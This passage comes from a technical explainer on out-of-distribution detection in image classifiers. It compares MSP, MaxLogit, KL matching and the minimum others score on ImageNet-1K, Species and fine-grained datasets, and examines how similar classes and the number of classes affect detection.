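| Places365 scenes | 79% | 83% | 64% | 59% |
| Mean of the six rows | 83.8% | 87.3% | 41.2% | 35.7% |

MaxLogit beat MSP on every set of photographs, by 2 to 7 points of AUROC. It did slightly worse than MSP on the blobs, although they were its greatest success with the Places365 classifier. The blobs came from the same source both times, so the result depends heavily on the classifier. MaxLogit's loss on the blobs also contradicts Hendrycks and colleagues' statement that it beat MSP on every OOD test set.

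The paper's main table gives different averages from the last row above, with an AUROC of 84.6% for MSP and 87.2% for MaxLogit, a gap of 2.6 points. The MSP and MaxLogit averages don't seem to cover the same tests. For MSP, the five rows without the blobs average exactly 84.6%, and the reported FPR95 of 44.2% also matches those rows. For MaxLogit, those five rows average 89.0%, and 87.2% matches the average of all six. The averages cover five test sets according to the caption, and an earlier version of the paper had no row for the blobs in its ImageNet results.

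In a like-for-like comparison, MaxLogit's lead is larger, at 3.5 points with the blobs and 4.4 points without them. However, the MSP result for blobs may be wrong. The detailed table gives MSP a mean of 85.2%, which is too high for its six entries even allowing for rounding. In the first version, MSP scored 87.4% on blobs, with almost the same FPR95 as in the final version. With that score, MSP's mean over the six sets would be about 85.1%, and MaxLogit's lead would shrink to about 2 points. MaxLogit's advantage on ImageNet-1K is therefore probably between 2 and 4 points, depending on which blob result is right and whether blobs should count.

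Two other methods had more trouble at this scale. A detector with a separate output trained to estimate confidence had an average AUROC of 76.9% on ImageNet-1K and 31.1% on Places365. An AUROC that far below 50% means that the detector usually scored OOD images as more familiar than in-distribution ones. The Mahalanobis method repeatedly failed with numerical errors on 1,000 classes. Combining MaxLogit with ODIN raised the average AUROC slightly, to 88.8% on ImageNet-1K and 86.5% on Places365.

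### The contrast with CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference between the detectors, with an average AUROC of 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for MaxLogit. Their argument predicts this result, because CIFAR-10 has few similar classes. They concluded that small-scale tests had hidden how useful the largest logit is, and reported further gains from it on ImageNet-21K and in road scenes.

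The comparison is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of similar classes because the CIFAR-10 classifiers use smaller images and different networks, and the OOD images differ too. The near tie also doesn't mean that the detectors are interchangeable on CIFAR-10. Liang, Hou and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and also got nearly equal averages, 89.83% for MSP and 89.90% for MaxLogit, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, MSP wrongly accepted 37% of the OOD images and MaxLogit 48%.

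The difference was especially clear on images from CIFAR-100, the OOD dataset most similar to the training data. MSP wrongly accepted 53% of them and MaxLogit 67%. MaxLogit again did better on images very different from the CIFAR-10 training photographs, with an AUROC of 94.2% on handwritten digits, compared with 92.6% for MSP.

### KL matching

In the first version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended a method called KL matching for ImageNet-1K and Places365, and used MaxLogit only for multi-label classifiers. In the final version, they recommended MaxLogit for these datasets too, and moved KL matching to the appendix as a check on the reasoning behind MaxLogit.

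KL matching starts from the observation that doubt is normal for some classes. A typical Norfolk terrier might get 60% for its own breed and 38% for Norwich terrier, so a new image with a similar split is nothing unusual. The method has two steps:

1. Run the classifier on held-out images and group them by predicted class. For each class $k$, average the softmax probabilities of its images to get a template $d_k$.
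2. For a new image, measure how far its probabilities are from each template, and use the smallest distance as the anomaly score.

The score is

$$\min_k \; \text{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid x) \,\|\, d_k\,\big], \qquad \text{KL}[p \,\|\, d] = \sum_{i} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{d_i}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A high score therefore marks the image as OOD. The held-out images don't need labels, because the method groups them by the classifier's predictions.

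Suppose a classifier has three classes with these templates:

| Template | Norfolk terrier | Norwich terrier | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk terrier | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Norwich terrier | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Teapot | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

A new image of a terrier gets probabilities of 0.55, 0.43 and 0.02. Its divergence from the Norfolk template is only 0.005, so KL matching scores it as familiar despite its low MSP. An image of an unfamiliar object gets 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80, with the 0.80 assigned to the teapot class. Images of teapots normally get 0.98 for that class, and the object's smallest divergence from any template is 0.32. KL matching therefore correctly ranks the object as less familiar than the terrier, while MSP reverses the order.

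In the experiments, KL matching averaged 88.7% on ImageNet-1K and 85.8% on Places365, about the same as MaxLogit:

| OOD images | ImageNet-1K, MaxLogit | ImageNet-1K, KL matching | Places365, MaxLogit | Places365, KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| Rademacher noise | 98% | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Blobs | 79% | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| Textures | 87% | 85% | 79% | 79% |
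| LSUN scenes | 77% | 79% | – | – |
| Places365 scenes | 83% | 79% | – | – |
| Places69 | – | – | 64% | 65% |

The result of the ImageNet-1K comparison depends on the blobs. Without them, MaxLogit has the higher average AUROC, 89.0% compared with 86.8% for KL matching. KL matching has a much higher average AUPR, 59.7% compared with 45.8%, but that comparison is doubtful. KL matching's AUPR is the same in the paper's first and final versions, while MSP's fell from 48.3% to 37.0%, although its AUROC hardly changed. A different share of OOD images in the test would explain the drop, and KL matching's figure would then come from an easier test than MaxLogit's.

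*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), a thesis by co-author Steven Basart, attributes MaxLogit's advantage over MSP to information that the softmax discards. The softmax keeps only the differences between an image's logits, so it can change which of two images scores higher, though it never changes which class comes first for one image. However, KL matching uses only softmax probabilities and still improved on MSP by about as much as MaxLogit did. The probabilities must therefore still contain much of the useful information, which MSP loses by keeping only the largest one. This favors the explanation based on similar classes, since KL matching corrects for their effect.

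The support is weaker than it appears from the averages. On Places365, KL matching gained most on blobs and textures, but only 4 points on new scenes. Basart's thesis also reports averages of 87.3% on ImageNet-1K and 80.0% on Places365 for KL matching, both lower than the paper's, and doesn't explain the difference. By the thesis's figures, KL matching recovers less than half of MaxLogit's gain on Places365.

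### MaxLogit as a baseline

MaxLogit is simpler than KL matching, which needs held-out images and a comparison with every template, and it became the more common choice. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) still uses MaxLogit as a baseline and gives a similar reason for it, that normalization can hide useful signals in the logits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) call MaxLogit the simplest and most powerful method, but they also found that some of the other high logits help. Their detector combines these with the largest logit and reduced FPR95 by 6.73% compared with MaxLogit on an ImageNet-1K benchmark.

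MaxLogit does not always beat MSP on a large set of similar classes. Liang, Hou and colleagues used CLIP to sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the many similar ones, by comparing each image with the class names. On three sets of unfamiliar images, a softmax score computed in the same way as MSP had an average AUROC of 77.15%, compared with 76.96% for MaxLogit. CLIP's logits measure the similarity between images and text, so they may behave differently from those of a ResNet-50 trained on the classes themselves. How much the largest logit helps therefore depends on the model as well as the classes.

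## From 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1K changes the images, and often the network, as well as the number of classes. Huang and Li ran a more controlled test in 2021 by staying within ImageNet-1K and varying how many of its classes the classifier learned. MSP got much worse as the number of classes grew, and they designed a new detector, the minimum others score, to avoid this.

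### Four sets of unfamiliar images

The experiment needed OOD images that show none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Huang and Li took them from four existing collections. For three of these, they picked suitable categories by hand and sampled images at random from those categories.

| Test set | Source | Part used | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 859,000 photographs of more than 5,000 species of plants and animals | 110 plant species | 10,000 |
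| SUN | 130,519 photographs of 397 kinds of scene | 50 kinds of scene, mostly natural | 10,000 |
| Places | Places365 | 50 kinds of scene, mostly natural | 10,000 |
| Textures | Photographs of surfaces and patterns | The whole collection | 5,640 |

The SUN and Places sets are nearly the same test. They share 38 of their 50 category names, including iceberg, swamp and wheat field, so an average over the four sets counts natural scenes almost twice. Most of the images also look very different from the animals and manufactured objects that make up most of ImageNet-1K, so the sets don't test whether a detector would notice, say, a new breed of dog. Later researchers also found ImageNet objects in some Places and Textures images, despite the selection by category.

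### More classes, more mistakes

Huang and Li trained ResNetv2-101 networks on 50 to 1,000 randomly chosen classes, with 700 images per class. MSP's FPR95, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted, averaged 17.34% across the four test sets with 50 classes and 76.94% with 1,000. On the iNaturalist plants alone, it rose from 21.02% to 63.36%.

Every class had the same number of training images, so a shortage of images can't explain this rise. The CIFAR experiments had left that possibility open. In a second version of the experiment, Huang and Li fixed the total at 35,000 images, which leaves 700 per class for 50 classes but only 35 per class for 1,000. MSP's FPR95 then rose by 56.74 points on iNaturalist, compared with 42.34 in the first version, and from 14.45% to 88.02% on Places. Having few images per class makes the problem worse, but about three quarters of the rise on iNaturalist occurred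 even with 700 per class. Training on all of ImageNet-1K, which has more than 700 images per class, didn't help. The average FPR95 was 76.96%, almost exactly the same as with 700 per class.

Huang and Li built the classifiers on a network that Google had trained on all 1,000 classes, and in their main experiments they retrained only its last layer. If they did the same here, the 50-class and 1,000-class classifiers used identical internal features, and the difference between them must come from the last layer and the choice of classes. But the 50-class classifier would then have benefited from features learned on 950 classes that were supposed to be excluded from its training. A network trained on 50 classes alone might do worse than 17.34%.

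### What else changes with the number of classes

Huang and Li attribute the drop to the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images, which has to enclose every class and so becomes more complicated as classes are added. Their experiment fits this explanation, but it fits several others equally well, because adding random classes changes more than the number of classes.

Similar-looking classes are more likely to appear together as the number of classes grows. If a random set of 50 ImageNet classes includes the Norfolk terrier, the chance that it also includes the Norwich terrier is 49 in 999, or about 5%. With 500 classes the chance is about 50%, and with all 1,000 it is certain. Accuracy almost certainly falls too, since choosing among 1,000 classes is harder than choosing among 50. Harder images tend to get a lower top probability, so a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images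 must be low enough to accept most of the hard ones. The lower threshold also lets OOD images through.

An OOD image also has more classes to resemble. A wildflower from iNaturalist might easily look like a daisy, which is one of the ImageNet-1K classes, but a random set of 50 of those classes has only a 5% chance of including the daisy. If each class independently had a 0.1% chance of resembling a given OOD image, the image would resemble at least one of 50 classes 5% of the time and at least one of 1,000 classes 63% of the time.

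Finally, many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor. A classifier with a class for only one of these objects can be confident, but one with classes for all three may divide the probability among them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, used human annotations to find such images and confirmed that classifiers are much less certain about them. Scores based on a classifier's uncertainty separated these images from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. The researchers argue that such scores measure doubt about which label is right, not doubt about whether any label is right.

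All four changes would make MSP worse, so the experiment can't tell how much each one contributes.

### Groups with an "others" class

The remedy proposed by Huang and Li starts from the idea that it is easier to tell whether an image shows some kind of animal than to tell which animal it shows. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the classes into groups of related ones. For ImageNet-1K, Huang and Li used eight: animals, artifacts, fungi, geological formations, natural objects, people, plants and a miscellaneous group.
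2. Add an extra class called "others" to every group, for images that belong elsewhere.
3. Apply a separate softmax within each group, so that the probabilities in each group sum to one.
4. Train the classifier to give the right answer in every group. For a photograph of a Norfolk terrier, that is "Norfolk terrier" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven.
5. For a new image, find the group with the lowest probability of "others", and flag the image as OOD if even this probability is high.

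In group $k$, which contains the set of classes $G_k$ including "others", the probability of class $c$ is

$$p_c^k(x) = \frac{e^{z_c^k}}{\sum_{c' \in G_k} e^{z_{c'}^k}}$$

where $z_c^k$ is the logit for that class. With $K$ groups, and $y_k$ as the right answer in group $k$, the training loss for one image is the sum of the ordinary losses:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_{y_k}^k(x)$$

The minimum others score is then

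$$S_{\text{MOS}}(x) = -\min_{1 \leq k \leq K} p_{\text{others}}^k(x)$$

The minus sign makes familiar images score higher, as with MSP. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability in any group, leaving out "others".

Suppose there are only two groups, one with two terrier breeds and one with a teapot. The first image shows a terrier whose breed is unclear, and the second shows a plant, which belongs to neither group.

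| Image | Animal group: logits for Norfolk, Norwich, others | Probability of "others" | Artifact group: logits for teapot, others | Probability of "others" | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 4, 4, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Plant | 0, 0, 3 | 0.91 | 1, 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The classifier gives each of the two breeds a probability of about 0.50, but this split doesn't affect the terrier's score. Both breeds are in the animal group, and together they leave little probability for "others".

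The method needs no images from outside the training set, because every photograph of a dog also serves as an example of "not a plant" and "not an artifact". But it requires training a new last layer, so unlike MSP, it can't be added to a classifier that has already been trained. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 75.16% compared with 75.20% for an ordinary softmax.

However, a class for everything else can miss images that don't resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unseen" class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. The minimum others score uses the rest of ImageNet as its examples of "others", so it should work best on OOD images that look more like some other group than like the one they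 might be mistaken for.

### Results on all 1,000 classes

Huang and Li compared the detectors on classifiers trained on all of ImageNet-1K. They included KL matching and the energy score, which combines all the logits, but left out MaxLogit. The table gives the FPR95 of each detector.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.69% | 79.98% | 81.44% | 82.73% | 76.96% |
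| Energy score | 64.91% | 65.33% | 73.02% | 80.87% | 71.03% |
| KL matching | 27.36% | 67.52% | 72.61% | 49.70% | 54.30% |
| Minimum others score | 9.28% | 40.63% | 49.54% | 60.43% | 39.97% |

The minimum others score accepted about half as many OOD images as MSP. It did best on the iNaturalist plants, where its FPR95 rose by only 4.76 points as the number of classes grew from 50 to 1,000, with 700 images per class. It did less well on textures, where KL matching outperformed it.

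KL matching's large advantage over MSP is some evidence for the look-alike explanation, because KL matching allows for the uncertainty that is normal for a class. But the size of the advantage depends on the measure. By AUROC, KL matching averaged 83.82% and MSP 79.29%, and the two were within half a point of each other on the SUN and Places scenes. The minimum others score led by AUROC too, with 90.11%.

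The minimum others score's lead over MSP doesn't extend to OOD images closely related to the known classes. *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (2022) compares detectors on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The minimum others score had an AUROC of 96.66% on OOD classes that differ broadly from the known ones, ahead of MSP's 92.62%, but on classes that differ only in fine detail it scored 70.00%, below MSP's 72.47%. The score's design makes this likely. An unknown breed of dog is still an animal, so the animal group is unlikely to classify it as "others".

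### What random groups reveal

If the method works because it puts similar classes together, grouping unrelated classes should make it fail. Huang and Li tested this by randomly assigning the 1,000 classes to eight groups of 125. They also tried a third grouping, in which an algorithm clustered classes whose images produced similar internal features in the network.

Random groups still had a lower FPR95 than MSP on three of the four test sets, all except SUN, and averaged 68.27% compared with 76.96% for MSP. Their advantage in AUROC was less clear. It was higher than MSP's on only two sets, though the average was 1.5 points higher. Random groups also reduced the classifier's accuracy by about one point.

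This gain probably comes from training the classifier to reject images that don't belong to a group, which ordinary training never does. It can't come mainly from protecting the score from competition between look-alike classes, because that requires them to share a group, and two given classes have only a 12% chance of landing in the same random group. When the two terriers are in different groups, each counts as "others" in the other's group. A terrier that could be either breed then gets a probability of around 0.5 for "others" in both groups, and its score worsens much as its MSP would. Part of MSP's weakness on 1,000 classes therefore seems fixable without addressing the similarity between classes.

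Most of the improvement does depend on which classes share a group. Random groups lowered the average FPR95 by 9 points compared with MSP, and ImageNet's own categories lowered it by 37. But the clusters, which reflect what the network itself treats as similar, lowered it by only 18. The number of groups matters as well, as these averages show:

| Number of groups | ImageNet's categories | Clusters | Random groups |
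|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.81% | 53.11% | 66.40% |
| 8 | 39.97% | 58.81% | 68.27% |
| 36 | 42.33% | 66.98% | 66.96% |
| 225 | 67.84% | 71.53% | 75.90% |
| 789 | 81.42% | 78.48% | 80.94% |

With 789 groups, most groups contain a single class plus "others", so similar classes are nearly always in different groups. All three versions do worse than MSP, as we would expect from the terrier example. The middle row is harder to explain if similarity is the main cause, because 36 clusters of similar classes did no better than 36 random groups. Similarity is probably one of the causes, but these tests don't show that it is the main one.

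### Experiments that hold something fixed

Later researchers have varied the possible causes more separately, though none of them has repeated the experiment with only the number of classes changing.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the 1,000 classes and varied the accuracy. They tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by different methods. Average detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard network, 76.19%, and then declined slightly. MSP improved steeply, which supports the idea that lower accuracy partly explains its decline on many classes. However, most of the less accurate networks had been trained adversarially, on images altered to fool the classifier. This training also shrinks the gaps between logits, so the lower accuracy may not have caused the worse detection. In Huang and Li's tests, better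 pretrained features improved both accuracy and detection, but retraining more layers improved accuracy and sometimes made detection worse.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, kept the number of classes at 100 and varied how similar they were. They trained one classifier on 100 dog breeds and another on 99 kinds of object and animal plus a single "dog" class that merged the 100 breeds. The OOD images came from 20 other ImageNet classes, none of them dogs. MSP had an AUROC of 95.2% with the 100 breeds and only 81.1% with the varied classes. If similar classes were enough to make MSP fail, its AUROC should have been lower with the breeds.

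The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because the familiar images changed too. When they all show dogs, anything else is easy to detect. But the look-alike argument was originally meant to explain why MSP does worse than scores based on logits, and the results support that explanation. The energy score beat MSP by 2.6 points with the 100 breeds, 97.8% to 95.2%, but was 0.4 points behind with the varied classes. Similar classes seem to put MSP at a disadvantage against other detectors even when detection is easy overall.

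In another experiment, Long and colleagues kept all the ImageNet-1K images but merged the classes into their parent categories, which left fewer classes and fewer look-alikes among them. They then trained a new classifier. On every OOD set, the best result from any detector was worse than with the original labels, although the size of the effect varied between detectors. Reducing the number of classes therefore doesn't help by itself. When Huang and Li reduced the number, they also removed the images of the classes they dropped, and the narrower range of familiar images may account for much of the improvement.

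Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found the opposite trend outside ImageNet. The images in *ICONIC-444* come from a sorting machine that photographed falling grains, nuts and other small objects against a plain blue background. The researchers trained classifiers on 7 almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, and 324 foods. Accuracy was similar, between 93% and 96%, but detection tended to improve as the number of classes rose, across all 22 detectors. Krumpl and colleagues contrast this trend with Huang and Li's result and suggest that the uniform background and the gradual range from similar to dissimilar classes may explain it.

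Similarity changed with the number of classes here too, but in the opposite direction. The 12 wheats all look alike, whereas many of the 324 foods are easy to tell apart. In random subsets of ImageNet, adding classes gives each class more look-alikes. The two trends can therefore both be right, and the number of classes is a poor predictor of MSP's performance without knowing how the classes relate to each other and to the OOD images.

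## ImageNet-21K and the Species test set

ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21K, which has 14.2 million images in 21,841 classes. Researchers mostly use the larger collection for pretraining, in which a network learns general features before it is adapted to a smaller task. Testing MSP at this scale is difficult because few photographs show something outside these classes. Hendrycks and colleagues built the Species test set to provide such photographs, partly in response to reports that pretraining on ImageNet-21K had nearly solved OOD detection.

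### The CIFAR results behind the dispute

The best-known of these reports is *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021). They used Vision Transformers (ViTs), networks that cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. They took ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, trained them further on one CIFAR dataset, and used the other as OOD data.

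With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, Fort and colleagues' best network had an AUROC of 92.1% with MSP and 96.2% with the Mahalanobis method, compared with about 85% for the best earlier method. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, the scores were 97.8% and 98.5%. When they tried to pick out the CIFAR-10 images by eye, they scored 96%.

Hendrycks and colleagues objected that more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has already learned to recognize ships, so a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship is new only to the last layer, which was trained on CIFAR-100. In their conference slides, they call this kind of test "invalid". It can show that a network rejects objects from its pretraining data, but not that it would reject something entirely new.

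The overlap probably explains only part of the result. Fort and colleagues compared two transformers with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-100, one pretrained with labels and one without. MSP scored 88.8% with the labels and 81.3% without them. Labels for ships and trucks may have caused this difference, but labels could also improve the features in general. A large ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached 83.7%, compared with 91.9% for a ViT of similar accuracy. Both were pretrained on the same overlapping classes, so the overlap can't explain that gap.

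### How the Species dataset was made

Species contains 714,379 photographs of 1,316 species, which Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. The species fall into ten groups, from 46 species of protozoa to 211 of mollusks, and none has its own class in ImageNet-21K. The cleaning had two steps:

1. A program scored the quality of each image, and the researchers discarded those below a cutoff.
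2. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, flagged low-quality or irrelevant images for removal.

Neither step checked for objects from ImageNet-21K's classes. The choice of species was meant to rule these out, but a species without its own class can still belong to a broader one. ImageNet-21K takes its labels from WordNet, a hierarchical database of concepts, and uses both broad and narrow ones. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) lists "animal" and "plant" among the classes. Strictly speaking, a photograph of a frog whose species has no class is therefore not OOD, because it shows an animal. Species actually tests whether a detector flags an organism because its particular kind is new.

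### Scores close to guessing

Hendrycks and colleagues tested three networks from Ridnik and colleagues without any further training:

- TResNet-M, a variant of ResNet designed to run fast on graphics processors;
- ViT-B-16, a Vision Transformer;
- Mixer-B-16, which also works on patches but has neither the convolutions of a ResNet nor the attention mechanism of a transformer.

All three models were trained on ImageNet-21K-P, a version of the dataset that omits classes with fewer than 500 images. This removes only 13% of the images but about half of the classes, leaving 11,221. The familiar images were the 50 per class that Ridnik and colleagues set aside for validation. The table gives the AUROC for each group, with the six animal groups first.

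| Group | Images | ResNet, MSP | ResNet, MaxLogit | ViT, MSP | ViT, MaxLogit | Mixer, MSP | Mixer, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 31,411 | 40.1% | 48.3% | 41.3% | 49.0% | 42.7% | 50.1% |
| Arachnids | 11,575 | 45.6% | 54.6% | 44.8% | 55.0% | 47.1% | 57.2% |
| Fish | 111,377 | 40.6% | 55.5% | 41.2% | 53.6% | 41.8% | 53.4% |
| Insects | 116,635 | 46.8% | 54.9% | 47.6% | 52.8% | 47.8% | 52.1% |
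| Mammals | 24,244 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 47.6% | 47.5% | 48.1% | 46.3% |
| Mollusks | 119,465 | 44.5% | 51.9% | 43.4% | 49.8% | 44.8% | 51.6% |
| Fungi | 163,049 | 66.0% | 76.8% | 63.9% | 76.1% | 63.7% | 76.4% |
| Microorganisms | 1,462 | 76.3% | 82.4% | 69.3% | 81.0% | 72.7% | 84.9% |
| Protozoa | 15,072 | 72.9% | 81.6% | 71.8% | 81.8% | 71.2% | 79.1% |
| Plants | 120,089 | 68.4% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 72.9% | 67.2% | 73.9% |
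| Mean | | 54.6% | 63.2% | 53.7% | 61.9% | 54.7% | 62.5% |

On Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale, MSP's averages count as failures and MaxLogit's as poor. The averages give the 1,462 microorganism images as much weight as the 163,049 fungus images. Weighting the groups by their number of images instead makes little difference, giving 53.7% for MSP and 63.2% for MaxLogit with the ResNet.

MaxLogit's average AUROC is about 8 points higher than MSP's with every network. With the ResNet, the gain ranges from 5 points on mammals to 15 on fish, where the AUROC rises from 40.6% to 55.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues' table shows MaxLogit behind MSP only on mammals, by 1.8 points with the Mixer and a negligible 0.1 points with the ViT, although they write that it beat MSP on every test set with all three networks.

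The ViT did no better than the other two networks. The scores show that pretraining on ImageNet-21K does not solve the problem by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that scaling up Vision Transformers does not make OOD detection trivial, but they tested only one size of transformer, so the experiment doesn't show what scaling does.

The results also don't directly contradict those of Fort and colleagues, who trained their networks further on 10 or 100 classes and got their best scores with the Mahalanobis method. That further training seems to matter, because in one of their illustrations, a transformer that had only been pretrained could tell classes apart, but its Mahalanobis scores didn't separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones well. A direct test of their claim would be to train a network further on CIFAR-100 and then show it objects that were missing from its pretraining.

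### What an AUROC below 50% means

MSP's AUROC was below 50% on all six groups of animals with all three networks. An AUROC of 40.6% on fish means that a random image of an unknown fish has a higher MSP than a random familiar image 59.4% of the time.

Reversing the rule, so that a high MSP marks an image as OOD, would raise the AUROC on fish to 59.4% but lower it on microorganisms from 76.3% to 23.7%. The reversal would help only someone who already knew what kind of OOD image to expect.

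### Why unknown animals look familiar

One possible cause is that many of the familiar images get a low MSP. Ridnik and colleagues show two photographs of cows, one labeled "cow" and the other "animal". A classifier trained on such labels is likely to divide its probability between the two classes, even when the photograph is clear. With an ordinary softmax, their networks' top prediction matched the label for only 38% to 46% of validation images, compared with 75% to 85% on ImageNet-1K. They attribute the drop mainly to the inconsistent labels.

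Image quality may add to the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues removed poor photographs from Species, while Ridnik and colleagues describe no such step for the validation images. But neither problem can explain the ResNet's 36-point gap between fish and microorganisms, because both groups are compared with the same familiar images.

A more likely reason for that gap is that the unknown animals have close relatives among the ImageNet-21K classes, which are as narrow as the whitetip shark and the grey kingbird. An unknown shark may look so much like a known one that the classifier names the known one with confidence. Microorganisms probably have fewer lookalikes among the classes. This would also explain why MaxLogit helps so little with animals, since a close resemblance produces a large logit as well as a high MSP. A list of the classes that the networks predicted for the unknown animals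 would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

The test images may also contain objects from the classifier's training classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found objects from ImageNet-1K's classes in 57% of the Species images they sampled. This also affects results for ImageNet-1K classifiers, which researchers test on Species too, as in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024).

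Contamination alone shouldn't push the AUROC below 50%, though, because contaminated images that score like other familiar images only pull the result toward 50%. Contamination also doesn't fit the pattern across groups. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that the fungi largely coincide with the ImageNet-1K class "mushroom", yet fungi are among the four groups that the detectors handled best.

It could still make both detectors look worse than they are. Suppose that a share $c$ of the test images are really familiar and score like other familiar images. The measured AUROC is then

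$$A = 0.5c + A_{\text{clean}}(1-c)$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the AUROC on the remaining images. With $c = 0.57$, the ResNet's averages of 54.6% and 63.2% would correspond to about 61% for MSP and 81% for MaxLogit on clean images. This is only a rough illustration, because the 57% refers to the classes of ImageNet-1K, and the true share for ImageNet-21K is unknown.

### Eleven softmaxes instead of one

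The training method raises another doubt about the comparison. To deal with the inconsistent labels, Ridnik and colleagues developed the semantic softmax, which works as follows:

1. Sort the classes into 11 levels by their number of ancestors in the hierarchy. "Animal" has none and belongs to level 0, while "swan" has four and belongs to level 4.
2. Apply a separate softmax to the logits of each level, as Huang and Li did for each of their groups.
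3. Give each training image the labels of its class and all its ancestors. A swan is also an aquatic bird, a bird, a vertebrate and an animal.
4. Train only the levels for which the image has a label. A photograph labeled "animal" trains level 0 alone, so the classifier incurs no penalty for also recognizing a cow.

A classifier trained in this way can give "swan", "bird" and "animal" probabilities near 1 at the same time. A single softmax over all 11,221 logits, however, splits the probability among these correct classes, which lowers the MSP. Suppose an image of a familiar swan gets a logit of 12 for the right class at each of its five levels, and 0 for all other classes. The right class at each level has a probability above 0.93 within that level, but the MSP over all the classes is only 0.20. An image with a logit of 12 for just one class and 0 for the rest would have an MSP of 0.94,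 even though its largest logit is the same.

Some of MaxLogit's advantage on Species might therefore come from avoiding competition between a class and its own ancestors, rather than between lookalikes such as two breeds of terrier. But competition with ancestors doesn't explain why MSP falls below 50% on animals, since an unknown fish also fits classes at several levels and should have a low MSP too.

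The method also causes problems for MaxLogit. The training loss never compares logits from different levels, so all the logits at one level can shift together without changing the loss. A logit of 12 may therefore mean different things at different levels. The deeper levels mostly contain specific kinds of animals and plants, and a photograph of a chair doesn't train the levels below its own label, so its largest logit could come from a level unrelated to chairs.

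The tested networks probably used this method. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their models came from Ridnik and colleagues, but they don't specify the training method or how they computed the MSP. The project's code page, *Official PyTorch Implementation* (Ridnik, Ben-Baruch and colleagues, 2021), offers ImageNet-21K versions of all three architectures. It reports semantic accuracy for the TResNet-M and the ViT, and its training example uses the semantic softmax. If the networks had an ordinary softmax, the inconsistent labels would still split probability between "cow" and "animal".

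In either case, Species does not isolate the effect of similar classes on MSP. MaxLogit did better than MSP in 28 of the 30 comparisons, which makes it the better choice for these networks. But its AUROC was between 46% and 57% on animals, which make up 58% of the images, so it barely distinguished unknown animals from familiar images.

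## Few classes that are hard to tell apart: birds, aircraft and road scenes

Datasets devoted to one kind of object can help separate the effect of similar classes from the effect of many classes, which the Species results can't do. A dataset of bird species or aircraft models has at most a few hundred classes, far fewer than ImageNet-1K, but nearly every class has look-alikes. If similar classes alone are enough to weaken MSP, it should do badly on these datasets even when the OOD images look nothing like a bird or an aircraft.

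### Unrelated images and held-out species

*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) ran this test on datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. For each dataset, they trained a ResNet-50 on most of the classes and held out the rest. The bird classifier, for example, had to detect both birds of the held-out species and images from the other three datasets.

The table gives MSP's results, averaged over three random choices of the held-out classes. "Caught" is the share of OOD images that the detector flags when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

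| Known classes | AUROC, unrelated images | AUROC, held-out classes | Caught, unrelated images | Caught, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 aircraft models | 95.0% | 80.7% | 71.2% | 21.4% |
| 150 car models | 97.7% | 90.3% | 87.4% | 56.1% |
| 150 butterfly species | 97.9% | 80.4% | 88.5% | 32.8% |
| 200 bird species | 93.4% | 77.1% | 68.7% | 22.4% |

MSP can detect unrelated images well even when the known classes are similar. With 200 bird species as the known classes, its AUROC on unrelated images is still 93.4%, which is "excellent" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. Similarly, in Long and colleagues' dog-breed experiment, MSP did well as long as the OOD images showed no dogs. The AUROC falls by 7 to 18 points when the OOD images are of the same kind as the known classes, even though the images from the known classes and their scores stay the same.

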